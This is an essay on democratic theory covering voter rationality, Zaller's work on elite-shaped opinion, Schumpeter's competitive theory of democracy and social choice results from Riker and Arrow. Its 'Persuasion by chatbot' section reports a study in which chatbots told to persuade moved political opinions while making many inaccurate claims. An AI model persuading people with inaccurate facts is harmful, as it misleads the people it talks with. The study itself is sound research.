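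Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, collected records of every fatal shark attack in American history and the county returns from every presidential election between 1872 and 2012. They found no systematic evidence that the attacks affected voting. Achen and Bartels's county result for New Jersey became smaller and weaker when Fowler and Hall made other reasonable choices in the analysis. Achen and Bartels had also found an effect in the towns of Ocean County, but it shrank when Fowler and Hall corrected errors in the data, and the other beach counties showed no similar effect.

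The published version of *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* adds placebo tests, which apply the same method to places and years without shark attacks. If the method often finds an "effect" in those cases, finding one in New Jersey is weak evidence that shark attacks changed votes. Achen and Bartels had reported about a 1 percent probability that chance alone would produce a result as large as theirs. According to Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?*, a better estimate is 32 percent.

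Achen and Bartels replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks in general sway elections, so the other attacks had no bearing on their case. This is a fair response to the national data, since most attacks do not ruin the summer for several resort towns, but it doesn't resolve the weaknesses in the New Jersey result. For now, the shark attacks are poor evidence that voters are irrational. Researchers are still studying the case, and *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) returned to it with attention to the tourist trade.

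Even if incumbents do lose votes after floods or droughts, that would not prove that voters blame them for the weather. *Learning about Voter Rationality*, an article in the American Journal of Political Science, points out that such events also change what voters can learn about those in office. Suppose voters know little about their mayor but intend to reelect her. A flood then shows them how well she prepared. Mayors who prepared well will win, as they would have anyway, but some who prepared badly will now lose. Mayors who were ahead will therefore lose more often after floods, even though no voter blames them for the rain. To show that voters are irrational, a researcher has to rule out this kind of learning.

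### Opinions that leaders supply

Schumpeter's claim that politicians shape opinion has better evidence. Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), argued that people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues. When interviewed, they put together answers from whatever ideas come to mind most easily, many of which reached them from politicians through the news. People who follow politics receive more of these messages and tend to accept those from their own side.

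One of his cases began in the late summer of 1971, when President Richard Nixon, a Republican, surprised the country by imposing controls on wages and prices. A survey of political activists was under way at the time. Zaller (1992) recounts in *The mainstream and polarization effects*, a chapter of the same book, that support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37 to 82 percent almost overnight. Democratic activists, who already tended to favor controls, hardly moved. The public as a whole became about ten points more favorable over the following weeks. The Republicans who changed most cared a great deal about politics, so ignorance or lack of interest cannot explain the change. Some of them may have reasoned that if a Republican president had resorted to controls, inflation must be serious. Schumpeter thought it sensible for consumers to follow expert advice on houses and cars,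 but he meant unbiased advice, which a president seldom gives about his own policy.

Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed American liberals became more favorable to the Vietnam War, while highly informed liberals turned against it. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, attributes this to the messages that reached each group. Pro-war messages were prominent enough to reach almost everyone, while the newer antiwar messages reached only the most attentive. If liberals had simply been working out for themselves what their values implied, it is not obvious why the moderately informed would first move toward supporting the war.

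The same article reports polls on the federal budget deficit. In 2007, under the Republican George W. Bush, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem. By 2011, under the Democrat Barack Obama, Republicans were more likely to say so, and the gap between the parties was widest among the best informed. This reversal is hard to explain by growth in the deficit, which might have raised concern in both parties. Voters can know the party line and consistently repeat it without judging the issue independently, so many of the steady opinions that Freeder and colleagues found may have come from the parties.

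### Persuasion by chatbot

Surveys cannot fully separate persuasion from choice, because people choose which leaders to trust, but experiments can do so by randomly assigning people to hear a persuasive case. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three such experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after exchanging messages with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

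A typical version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. When they contacted participants in the first experiment again a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Chatbots told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling worked less well than giving facts, and some psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than half a point. Each additional factual claim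 was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

Schumpeter, by contrast, thought that political advertising succeeds by avoiding rational argument. He also expected people to take in information only where it fits what they already believe, yet the chatbots most moved people who disagreed with them, although those people also had more room to move. The results better fit his warning about selective truth, which he called "an attempt to lie by speaking the truth". He thought that political persuasion is most misleading when it uses facts, because the persuader selects them.

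Many of the chatbots' factual claims were also wrong. Fact-checking rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. The most persuasive model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, had 62 percent of its claims rated accurate when told to use information, compared with 78 percent when given other instructions. The errors may have been a by-product of making so many claims, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

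The experiments show that a short conversation can change what people say about a political issue, and that part of the change lasts. They don't show that anyone could manufacture a whole country's opinion this way. The participants were paid volunteers on a survey site who heard one side, while voters in an election hear rival campaigns and can ignore them all. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through long, fact-filled political conversations outside a survey. Changing someone's opinion this way also isn't always manipulation, because a person who gives up a mistaken view after hearing accurate and relevant facts has learned something, even if the chatbot's operator had other motives.

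### Opinions that leaders cannot easily change

Twenty years after his book, Zaller concluded that he had overstated the importance of opinions that leaders shape. One reason was Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans adopt their leaders' positions but give them little weight when they vote. Partisans repeat the party line to interviewers consistently enough that it looks like conviction, but they don't care much about it, so politicians who treat these answers as demands may gain less support than they expect.

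Some voters keep their opinions on abortion even when their party disagrees. Achen and Bartels studied 935 Americans interviewed in 1982 and again in 1997. Only nine had no opinion on abortion in 1982. Views on abortion were almost as stable over those fifteen years as party loyalty (the correlations between the two interviews were 0.59 and 0.63). When the parties took opposing sides, some people adjusted their views to fit their party, but others changed parties and kept their views. Women, who on average knew and cared more about the issue, were more likely than men to change parties. Schumpeter's account would lead one to expect this pattern if abortion feels close to people's own lives, and his only mistake was to assume that few national issues feel that close, apart from those involving money.

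Politicians may also hold back because they fear opinions that voters have not yet expressed. In 1963, Zaller writes, President John F. Kennedy thought the United States had no future in Vietnam, but he believed voters would turn him out if he let Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time did not show that voters felt so strongly. However, Republicans had campaigned against communism since the late 1940s, and Kennedy expected them to make any defeat an issue at the next election. If he was right about the voters, politicians had helped to create the opinion he feared.

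## What did Schumpeter leave for voters to do?

Citizens who have no settled view on most policies can still choose between two people who want to govern them. Schumpeter built his own theory on this more modest ability in the chapter that follows *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*. Voters choose a government, directly or through a parliament, and the government then decides the issues. Even then, voters seldom take the initiative. Would-be leaders put themselves forward, and voters choose among them.

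### What follows from reversing the order

Schumpeter first claimed that his definition gives observers a usable test. In an earlier chapter of *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1943 in its British edition), he had rejected defining democracy as government approved by the people, because many autocracies and oligarchies had enjoyed the fervent support of nearly all classes. Approval still brings much of what people value in democracy, such as citizens' confidence in their government. Whether rivals may compete for votes is a narrower question than whether the people approve of their government, and usually easier to answer.

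The new definition also accounts for leadership. Schumpeter thought that groups almost always act by accepting a leader, and that the classical doctrine credited voters with more initiative than they have. In his theory, manufactured will is a normal part of politics. Genuine demands are too, as long as a leader thinks taking them up will win votes.

Schumpeter thought democracy's only connection with individual freedom was the free discussion that normally comes with open competition, and that even this link could be "tampered with". He explained in a footnote that everyone is free to compete for leadership in the sense that everyone is free to start another textile mill. The law allows a weaver to open a mill, but most weavers could never afford one.

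Voters' only regular control over their leaders is to refuse to reelect them. Public anger sometimes brings down a minister or forces a change of policy between elections, but Schumpeter called these episodes exceptional and "contrary to the spirit of the democratic method". He may have underestimated the power to vote leaders out, because it can influence even those who never lose an election. In Zaller's account, Kennedy feared losing Vietnam because of what voters might do later.

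Schumpeter's rejection of the democratic case for proportional representation also follows from the reversal. He agreed with critics that the system could produce weak governments in times of stress, but his argument didn't depend on this.

### Gladstone's Midlothian campaign

Schumpeter's main example is the campaign that returned William Gladstone to power in Britain in 1880. In his telling, the Conservative prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, had good reason to expect another victory. He had governed for almost six years and recently won a showy diplomatic success at the Congress of Berlin. Gladstone had given up the leadership of the Liberal party years before. In 1879 he began a series of speeches, known as the Midlothian campaign after the Scottish seat he was contesting, and roused the country over Turkish atrocities. The official party had nothing to do with the campaign, and several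 of its leaders disapproved. The Liberals won a crushing victory and had to take Gladstone back as leader.

According to the official theory, voters elect a parliament and parliament chooses the prime minister. In 1880 members of parliament had little choice, because many of them owed their victory to Gladstone. Schumpeter concluded that parliament normally decides who will govern "by acceptance rather than by initiative", much as voters do. He added that a prime minister leads both a party and parliament as a whole, and may also have a personal following in the country, which is useful for disciplining rebels. Gladstone defended the official theory after losing the election of 1874, arguing that he should still meet parliament because only parliament could dismiss him.

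In the Midlothian campaign, Gladstone chose the question on which people would vote, but it is less clear that he also supplied their answer. He could not have roused people who were indifferent to massacres, and he can hardly have created their moral feelings in a few months of speeches. Schumpeter reported a general opinion that Disraeli would have won if he had called an election as soon as he returned from Berlin. If so, voters' choices depended heavily on what leaders had recently put before them, but voters may also have learned something between his return and the election. Schumpeter gave no evidence that the speeches decided the election rather than something else, such as the state of trade. He called the case an oversized specimen of a normal type and listed other prime ministers who differed from Gladstone only in degree, but he did not examine their elections.

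### Laws as a by-product

Schumpeter explained legislation the way economists explain production. The social purpose of production is to supply people's needs, such as food and clothing, but an economist explains what a bakery does by starting from the baker's wish to make a profit. Similarly, a parliament's social purpose is to make laws, but its members make them in the course of competing for office. After defeating the government over its policy in Jamaica, the nineteenth-century British politician Robert Peel remarked that "Jamaica was a good horse to start". Schumpeter compared members of parliament to armies fighting over a hill, which they want only because holding it will help them beat the enemy.

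One English custom supports this account. A bill's second reading is an early vote on its principle, and when a major government bill passed that vote only narrowly, the government usually dropped it. Members who cared only about the bill would have had little reason to vote for it, since it was not going to become law. Their votes make sense if the question was whether the government should stay in office.

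Schumpeter likewise defined a party as a group whose members act together to win power, which in his view explained how rival parties can adopt almost the same program. He rejected the definition given by the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, who had described a party as a group of people who promote the public welfare on a principle they all share. Schumpeter argued that principles may be important to a party's success, just as brands may be to a department store's, but that they do not define the party.

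Politicians who compete for votes can still pass good laws, just as bakers feed a city while pursuing profits. Schumpeter thought that politicians, like business people, could have ideals and a sense of duty, but he believed that competition explains more of their behavior than these motives do. He quoted a remark attributed to a very successful politician, that businessmen do not understand that "exactly as they are dealing in oil so I am dealing in votes".

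Competition disciplines parties less than it disciplines firms, such as a baker who soon loses customers by selling bad bread. Körösényi (2011), in *Innovative leadership and the politics of disequilibrium*, finds three reasons for this in Schumpeter's account. Only a few parties compete, the winner has a monopoly until the next election, and citizens judge policies less well than they judge goods. Voters, unlike shoppers, also get what other people chose. The pursuit of office is therefore less likely to produce good laws than the pursuit of profit is to produce good bread. Körösényi stresses that Schumpeter saw no invisible hand guiding political competition toward the public good.

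Schumpeter's politicians also differ from the parties in Downs's later theory, which behave like firms that adjust to existing demand. If voters are spread from left to right, two competing parties will both move toward the median voter, who has as many voters to the left as to the right. Körösényi argues that Schumpeter's leaders are more like the entrepreneurs in his economic theory, who create demand for something new. Schumpeter wrote of the economy, "Add as many mail-coaches as you please, you will never get a railroad". Gladstone fits this description because he changed what the election was about instead of looking for the middle position on an old question.

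Körösényi also argues that too much competition would discourage political innovation. If elections took place every few months, a leader would have little reason to attempt anything that took years to show results. This argument is a reasonable extension of Schumpeter's economics, but his chapters on democracy only hint at it.

### Five conditions for success

Schumpeter thought that choosing a government by competition for votes took much of its leaders' time and energy away from governing. A British prime minister was lucky to have a couple of hours in the morning for real work while parliament was sitting. Schumpeter compared a prime minister to a rider so busy staying in the saddle that he cannot plan his route. He also thought that competition encouraged short-term thinking, and that the qualities that make a good candidate might not make a good administrator. Yet some democracies had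 done well. The generals of the Roman republic owed their commands to elections, and despite some disasters they performed remarkably well on the whole. He concluded that democracy's success must depend on conditions outside the method of choosing leaders.

Schumpeter considered a democracy successful if it keeps going without resorting to undemocratic methods and handles its problems in a way that "all interests that count politically" can accept in the long run. He set out the conditions for success under four headings and ended the last with a discussion of tolerance, which Piano counts as a fifth condition in *What is “Schumpeterianism” anyway?*

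- Politicians must be of high enough quality. Schumpeter thought the only effective guarantee was a social class that goes into politics as a matter of course, open to newcomers but not too open. He believed that only England fully met this condition. The politicians of Germany's Weimar Republic were mostly honest and conscientious, but he considered most of them below par because able Germans avoided politics.
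- Politicians must not decide too much. Parliament can decide whether to have a criminal code and settle a few disputed points, but it should leave the rest to specialists. The state can still do a great deal, provided that bodies such as courts and independent agencies do much of it without political direction.
- The country needs a well-trained bureaucracy with its own traditions, strong enough to guide ministers and, if necessary, instruct them.
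- Everyone must show what he called democratic self-control. Groups must obey laws they dislike, the opposition must not upset the government at every opportunity, and voters must resist "the crook and the crank".
- People must tolerate differences of opinion, even when a speaker attacks their most vital interests or cherished ideals.

Two of these conditions, the limit on political decisions and the strong bureaucracy, protect policy from the competition for votes that Schumpeter used to define democracy. This is consistent with his theory, because a country can elect its leaders and still leave interest rates to a central bank. But the more such bodies decide, the less voters can change by replacing the government.

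The evidence for the conditions is thin. Schumpeter relied on sketches of a few countries, and he admitted that Weimar failed for many reasons. The reasoning could also be circular, because after a democracy collapses it is easy to say that its politicians were too weak or its voters too impatient. To test the claim, someone would have to measure these qualities before knowing which democracies survived.

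### Telling voters to leave politicians alone

Schumpeter thought democratic self-control required voters to understand that, once they have elected someone, "political action is his business and not theirs". In his view, they should not instruct their representatives, as French voters did before the revolution of 1789, or bombard members of parliament with letters and telegrams. He called all such interference "political back-seat driving".

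Saying that voters must hold back sounds odd in a theory that claims only to describe democracy. In Schumpeter's defense, he was saying that democracy will last only if voters hold back, which does not imply that they have a duty to do so. Similarly, a doctor who says that a patient must rest in order to recover is making a prediction, and the patient may have reasons to get up anyway.

But he offered very little evidence for this prediction. He asserted that successful democracies in large and complicated societies had "invariably" been hostile to back-seat driving, and had even resorted to secret diplomacy and lying about their intentions. He named no democracy that had failed because its citizens wrote to their representatives too often. Even if politicians in successful democracies often deceived voters, that would not show that the deception helped those democracies succeed.

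The demand does not follow from his definition either. Politicians can compete for votes while voters tell them what would win or lose their support. A politician has reason to read these letters, just as a firm is usually glad to hear from customers before they go elsewhere. Schumpeter had also said that open competition normally brings free discussion, and citizens who can discuss politics freely will sometimes tell their representatives what to do.

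Schumpeter's language suggests that he wanted to do more than describe democracy accurately. When he called revolts between elections contrary to the "spirit" of democracy, he was judging events that his theory should only have described. His idea of success also involves a judgment, because it includes only the interests that count politically. A person can therefore accept his definition and much of his account of leadership without sharing these judgments, and can still write regularly to a member of parliament.

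### Who counts as the people?

Schumpeter refused to define democracy by how many people can vote. He would "leave it to every *populus* to define himself", using the Latin word for a people. He pointed out that every country excludes at least children as unfit to vote. But fitness is a matter of opinion, and some societies have sincerely believed that poor people, women or religious dissenters were unfit. He argued that if an age limit is compatible with democracy, these exclusions must be too, as long as the society accepts the reason for them, whatever an outside observer thinks. His examples included Germany's exclusion of Jews from citizenship and the denial of the vote to many Black people in the American South. He wrote that people who object to such rules should attack the beliefs about race, sex or property behind them rather than call the society undemocratic.

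The American political scientist Robert Dahl objected that this would let a small ruling group count as "the people". In *Joseph A. Schumpeter and The Theory of Democracy*, Elliott (1994) makes a similar point using ancient Athens, where slaves and other non-citizens made up at least 90 percent of the population.

Schumpeter accepted much of this conclusion. In a footnote he remarked that Bolsheviks regarded everyone outside their party as unfit to take part in politics, so the party's rule did not by itself make the Soviet Union undemocratic. He thought the country was undemocratic because the party itself was run undemocratically, "as obviously it is". By this reasoning, a country could be democratic if its ruling party held honest elections among its own members, even if nobody else could vote.

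Dahl's objection is strong because a regime can be democratic toward its voters without being democratic toward everyone it governs, and Schumpeter's test covers only the voters. The comparison with children is also weak, since children grow up and get the vote, while a woman excluded for her sex may never get it. Schumpeter said that a society accepts the reasons for an exclusion, but he did not say whether the excluded people had to accept them. If their opinion does not count, he has already assumed that they are not part of the people.

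Exclusion from the vote matters even in Schumpeter's own account. Politicians take up a group's demands because they hope to win votes, so they have little reason to take up the demands of people who cannot vote. Those people also cannot help vote a government out. A minimalist can repair the definition by requiring that nearly all adults be able to vote. But that requirement has to come from a further belief about who is entitled to a say, because politicians can compete fiercely and fairly for the votes of very few people.

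Schumpeter's narrower usage still has some value for historians, who can use it to describe the competition for office in eighteenth-century Britain, when few people could vote. But they could describe that competition without calling it democracy.

### How elitist was Schumpeter?

Readers have long called this an elitist theory. Elliott quotes the political philosopher C. B. Macpherson, who called it elitist because self-chosen groups of leaders play the main part, and pluralist because it assumes a society of people with many interests. Scholars still disagree about whether Schumpeter admired the leaders he described and whether he wanted to keep ordinary people out of politics.

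The political scientist John Medearis believes that Schumpeter did want to keep voters out. In *Why Joseph Schumpeter Hated Democracy*, an interview with Gude, he traces the theory to Schumpeter's alarm at the rise of the working class. During the First World War, Schumpeter wrote memoranda advising the Austro-Hungarian nobility to form a conservative party and start a newspaper so that they could dominate democratic politics instead of ignoring it. Around the end of the war, according to Medearis, Schumpeter also held a second, "transformative" conception of democracy. Elected councils were taking over factories in Germany, or trying to, and he saw that democratic practices could spread through the economy and change the whole society. He thought this was a workable path to socialism and disliked it. Medearis argues that Schumpeter later defined democracy as only a competition among elites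 in response to that threat.

Richard Swedberg's introduction to Schumpeter's book supports part of this account. He describes the young Schumpeter as a firm conservative who valued democracy only as a means of modernizing the empire. But a conservative motive doesn't make the theory false, and it can't show what each argument in the book was meant to do.

Piano, a political theorist, argues that scholars have exaggerated Schumpeter's respect for elites because they read his chapters on democracy without the rest of the book. Elsewhere, Schumpeter compared French parliamentary politics to a parlor game and accused the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck of completely misunderstanding the socialists he tried to suppress. He thought intellectuals talked about everything because they understood nothing. Piano concludes that Schumpeter was describing what people had come to call democracy and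 never offered competition for leadership as an ideal.

Jackson (2025), in *Modern Machiavellians Reconsidered*, reports that Piano's later book argues that Schumpeter used "sardonic irony" to push a decaying ruling class to reform itself. Piano's own view is less forgiving of elections. She argues in *What Is Democracy Beyond Elections* (2025) that calling them democratic hides the power of the wealthy and helps demagogues claim to speak for the people.

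Körösényi prefers to call Schumpeter a theorist of competitive leadership. In his reading, the important people are political innovators such as Gladstone, whose rivals can defeat them. He rejects Medearis's claim that Schumpeter's 1942 definition of democracy left no room for political innovation under capitalism.

Piano's evidence refutes the idea that Schumpeter thought elites were generally wise, but it does not show that he wanted ordinary people to have more power. His conditions for democracy's success suggest that he wanted a better ruling class, even if he despised the existing one. He wanted a class of people brought up to govern, officials who could instruct ministers, and voters who kept quiet between elections. Körösényi is right that competition makes these leaders replaceable, but in Schumpeter's account their replacements nearly always come from another group of would-be leaders.

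## Can voting reveal what the people want?

William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that an election might not show what the people as a whole want, even if every voter had clear and lasting preferences. He thought the problem lay in combining preferences, so, as Ingham (2013) explains in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, his argument does not depend on Schumpeter's doubts about voters.

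Riker used "populism" to mean the view that what the people want as a body ought to be policy, and that people are free when their wishes are law. A populist in this sense need not be hostile to elites. Riker used "liberalism" to mean the view that the function of voting is "to control officials, and no more" (quoted in Kurrild-Klitgaard 2014, *Empirical social choice*). His liberalism is therefore a minimalist conception of democracy. According to the economist Pierre Lemieux, who reviewed the book for the Cato Institute, Riker began as a populist and changed his mind after some twenty years of thinking about voting theory. He concluded that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty".

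### One set of ballots, three winners

Suppose that 100 voters rank three candidates. Forty of them prefer A to B and B to C. Another 35 prefer C to B and B to A, and the remaining 25 prefer B to C and C to A. The winner depends on how the officials count:

| Voting rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices only) | 40 | 25 | 35 | A |
| Runoff between the top two | 40 | out | 60 | C |
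| Head-to-head contests won | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Borda score | 80 | 125 | 95 | B |

Plurality elects A, whom 60 of the 100 voters rank last. In a runoff against A, C wins with the support of B's voters. Yet in head-to-head votes, B would beat A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. The Borda count, which gives a candidate two points for each first-place ranking and one for each second-place ranking, also elects B. The voters have the same honest rankings throughout, so the different winners result only from the rules.

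A populist could reply that B is plainly the people's choice, because a majority prefers B to each rival. That is persuasive here, but other cases are harder. In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, the political theorist Gerry Mackie (2009) describes an electorate in which 51 percent rank A first, B second and C third, 35 percent prefer B to C and C to A, and 14 percent prefer C to B and B to A. A beats each rival head to head by 51 to 49. But 49 percent of voters rank A last, while everyone ranks B first or second, and the Borda count elects B. Reasonable people can disagree about whether the people want A or B.

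Riker found a real example among scientists who had to choose trajectories for a space mission to Jupiter and Saturn. As Kurrild-Klitgaard recounts, two voting methods produced one winning set of trajectories from the scientists' rankings, two others produced a different set, and plurality would have produced a third.

### Majorities that go in circles

In some cases no option can beat all the others. Ingham's example is a country at war that can escalate, carry on as before or withdraw. Imagine that its citizens fall into three equal groups:

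- The doves would most like to withdraw and would least like to escalate.
- The centrists would most like to carry on and would least like to withdraw.
- The all-or-nothing voters would most like to escalate, but would rather withdraw than carry on.

Two thirds of the country prefer withdrawing to carrying on, two thirds prefer carrying on to escalating, and two thirds prefer escalating to withdrawing. Each citizen ranks the options consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Whatever the government does, two thirds of its citizens would have preferred the same alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. The country in this example has no Condorcet winner, the theorists' term for an option that no majority would trade for another.

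### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other rule could avoid such trouble. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, and proved in 1951 that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is consistent, so that if it places X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it places X at least as high as Z.
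- If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking places X above Y.
- The collective ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on what they think of Z. Arrow called this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting on pairs of options fails the consistency condition, as the war example shows. The Borda count always gives a consistent ranking, but it violates independence. In *Can Populism Be Defended?*, the political scientist Keith Dowding (2006) illustrates this with an example adapted from Mackie. Five people from a business school and four teetotal theologians are attending a reception that will serve only one drink. The business people like beer best and coffee second, while the theologians put coffee first and beer last. With six drinks on the list, coffee gets 40 points and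 beer 25. The organizer then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business people rank all four between beer and coffee, and the theologians rank all four below beer. Beer now wins by 61 points to 56, although nobody has changed how they rank coffee against beer.

Mackie thinks Arrow never adequately justified the independence condition, and that a good rule may use the extra information in a full ranking. For example, the theologians rank beer last, which seems to show how much they dislike it. Dowding replies that the Borda count measures how many other drinks are ranked between two options, not how strongly voters feel about them. An organizer can change that number by adding drinks to the list. He would protect the theologians by giving them a right to something they can drink, much as constitutions protect religious minorities from ordinary votes.

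Arrow's theorem shows that each voting rule must break one of the conditions for some combination of rankings, not that every election goes wrong. It covers rankings of any kind, and scholars have applied it to measures of poverty, the choice between scientific theories and, more recently, the training of AI systems.

### Strategic voting and control of the agenda

Riker expected some populists to accept all this but still adopt one reasonable rule in advance and treat its winner as the people's choice. He replied that voters and politicians can manipulate any rule.

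Voters do so by voting strategically, or misreporting their preferences to get a better result. In the runoff among the 100 voters, C wins, the worst result for A's 40 supporters. If 11 of them vote for B in the first round, B has 36 votes, C has 35 and A has 29. B then beats C in the runoff, and A's supporters get their second choice instead of their third. The theologians could likewise pretend to prefer vodka, whisky, gin and wine to beer, which would cut beer's score to 45 and let coffee win. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every voting method for three or more options sometimes lets voters gain by misreporting their preferences, unless one person dictates the result. Dowding notes an exception for lotteries in which officials draw one ballot at random and follow it.

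Politicians can also control the agenda by deciding which options people vote on and in what order. If the divided country's parliament votes on two options at a time, its speaker can get any result by saving the preferred option for last. A speaker who wants to escalate the war first has members choose between withdrawing and carrying on. Withdrawal wins, and then loses to escalation. A speaker who wants to withdraw would start with a vote between escalating and carrying on.

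Riker was most interested in politicians who raise a new issue to split their opponents. His best-known example was Abraham Lincoln, who in his view broke the Democratic Party's dominance by putting slavery on the political agenda. Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 with about 40 percent of the vote, and Riker argued that another voting method would have elected Stephen Douglas or perhaps John Bell.

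An observer who sees only the votes cannot tell which ones are sincere. Riker inferred that all outcomes are meaningless, even those that nobody manipulated, because nobody can tell which ones were manipulated. In *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that this treats a possibility as a fact. Dowding compares the inference to deciding that he can never know what his wife has said because he didn't catch what she just said. Mackie adds that nobody can manipulate an agenda without a good idea of what the voters prefer. If manipulators can find that out, other people should be able to as well.

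### When opinions lie on one line

Voting theory also gives populists some support. Suppose that A, B and C in the first example stand on the left, in the center and on the right, and that voters prefer candidates closer to their own position. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that in such cases the median voter's position can beat every other, so no cycle can arise. With 40 voters on the left and 35 on the right, the median voter is among B's 25 supporters, and B wins both head-to-head contests. Downs's prediction that two parties will converge on the median voter rests on the same reasoning.

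B is a natural answer to what this electorate wants, but neither plurality nor the runoff elects B. Real elections may also fail to elect such candidates. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports simulations by Nicholas Miller based on English elections from 1992 to 2010. Where one candidate could have beaten every other, plurality failed to elect that candidate in roughly a quarter of the cases. Two rules that use voters' rankings almost never failed to do so.

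The favorable result depends on voters seeing the options along a single line. The all-or-nothing voters don't see them that way, since they like the middle course in the war least. Many decisions also involve several questions at once. Suppose three regions must divide 90 million dollars by majority vote, and each wants as much as possible. If they start with 30 million each, North and South can outvote East and take 45 million each. East can then offer South 50 million and keep 40 million, which leaves North with nothing and a reason to make its own offer. Under every possible division, some pair of regions could both get more by agreeing to a different one.

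Ingham explains that this is typical of choices with several dimensions, even when everyone likes compromise. A legislator who cares mostly about schools can give way on roads to one who cares mostly about roads, so there is nearly always some change that a majority would welcome. Even if a Condorcet winner exists, a tiny shift in preferences is enough to remove it. Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved in the 1970s that under such conditions a series of majority votes can lead almost anywhere, and Riker took this to be the normal state of politics.

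Some deliberative democrats hope that discussion will lead people to view an issue along a single dimension. Ingham describes an experiment by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues in which discussion had this effect. But the participants' preferences already yielded a Condorcet winner before the discussion, so the experiment doesn't show that discussion can eliminate a cycle.

### How common are cycles?

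Riker believed that cycles were almost everywhere, though usually hidden. In *Democracy Defended*, the fullest reply, Mackie (2003) argues that they are rare and seldom important. Early estimates made cycles look likely because researchers assumed that every possible ranking was equally common. People live in the same world and want many of the same things, so their rankings resemble one another. Mackie also argues that, for this reason, the usual voting rules tend to agree when researchers apply them to real preferences, even if they disagree in invented examples. Miller's English simulations suggest that plurality is a partial exception.

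Mackie also reexamined Riker's historical cases, including the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, a proposal to ban slavery in land taken from Mexico, and the Powell amendment of the 1950s, which would have denied federal money to segregated schools. Riker saw a cycle behind each, but Mackie found none. He also found that politicians had openly told their colleagues they were voting strategically, so their true preferences were known. He rejected Riker's account of the 1860 election too.

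Later counts of cycles fall between Riker's view and Mackie's. Adrian Van Deemen, whose survey Kurrild-Klitgaard summarizes, found them in about 9 to 10 percent of 265 collective choices that researchers had examined. He thought the evidence too weak to settle how much they matter. Malthe Munkøe studied how Danish parties chose mayors after the 2009 local elections and found likely cycles in 4 of 97 cases. The Romanian presidential election of the same year probably contained one as well. Polls suggested that voters preferred Crin Antonescu to Traian Băsescu, and Mircea Geoană to Antonescu, but Băsescu beat Geoană in the runoff with 50.33 percent of the vote. The margin was so small, and allegations of fraud so common, that Geoană could easily have won, and then there would have been no cycle. These figures are well below what Riker claimed, but most of them come from choices among a few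 named options. In theory, cycles should arise mainly in matters such as budgets and taxes, where the possibilities are endless and nobody can collect full rankings.

Mackie answers that even in choices with several dimensions, groups settle on stable outcomes near the center of opinion. Ingham accuses him of confusing cyclical preferences with cycling among policies, in which a committee adopts one policy after another and returns to where it began. A committee whose members have cyclical preferences can still settle permanently on one policy, even though a majority would have preferred something else all along. Mackie cites laboratory experiments in which groups reached stable decisions, but the researchers had designed them to have no Condorcet winner, so the stability cannot show that cyclical preferences are rare.

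Mackie's point about the center holds despite this criticism. If a majority would have preferred a slightly different policy close to the one adopted, populists have lost little. The point applies less well to dividing money, where there is no obvious center. Mackie observes that legislatures often give every region a share anyway, perhaps because their members care about fairness.

Dowding agrees partly with Mackie and partly with Riker. He calls Mackie's historical work the finest part of the book and agrees that controlling the agenda seldom works on professional politicians, who are too canny. But he faults Mackie for setting aside a clear case because Mackie found it distasteful. In that case, Charles Plott and Michael Levine arranged a flying club's agenda to steer its choice of planes. Dowding still thinks Riker was right that voting cannot reveal what the public truly wants. People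 vote for someone on the ballot, who is seldom the person they would most like to see in office. Similarly, someone who buys beer shows only that they prefer it to champagne at those prices. This claim is more modest than Riker's, because it allows that votes can still tell us a lot, just as a shopkeeper can learn a lot from what people buy.

### Legitimacy and control without a popular will

Ingham (2018) argues in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory* that the dispute over how often cycles occur matters less if populism is a claim about what makes an election legitimate. He imagines an election in which the candidates are honest, the voters are well informed and decent, and the count is accurate, but the majorities form a cycle. If a result is legitimate only when no majority prefers another candidate, then no result of this election can be legitimate. Ingham finds that absurd,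 since nobody has done anything wrong. Even if such an election is very unlikely, it can still show that the principle is mistaken.

Borda scores never form a cycle, so a populist could define the people's will as whatever the Borda count ranks first. But whether the people prefer coffee to beer would then depend on where they rank gin. Ingham doubts that anyone means this by the will of the people. Treating votes as judgments about the common good instead of personal wishes does not help either, since majority judgments can also form a cycle.

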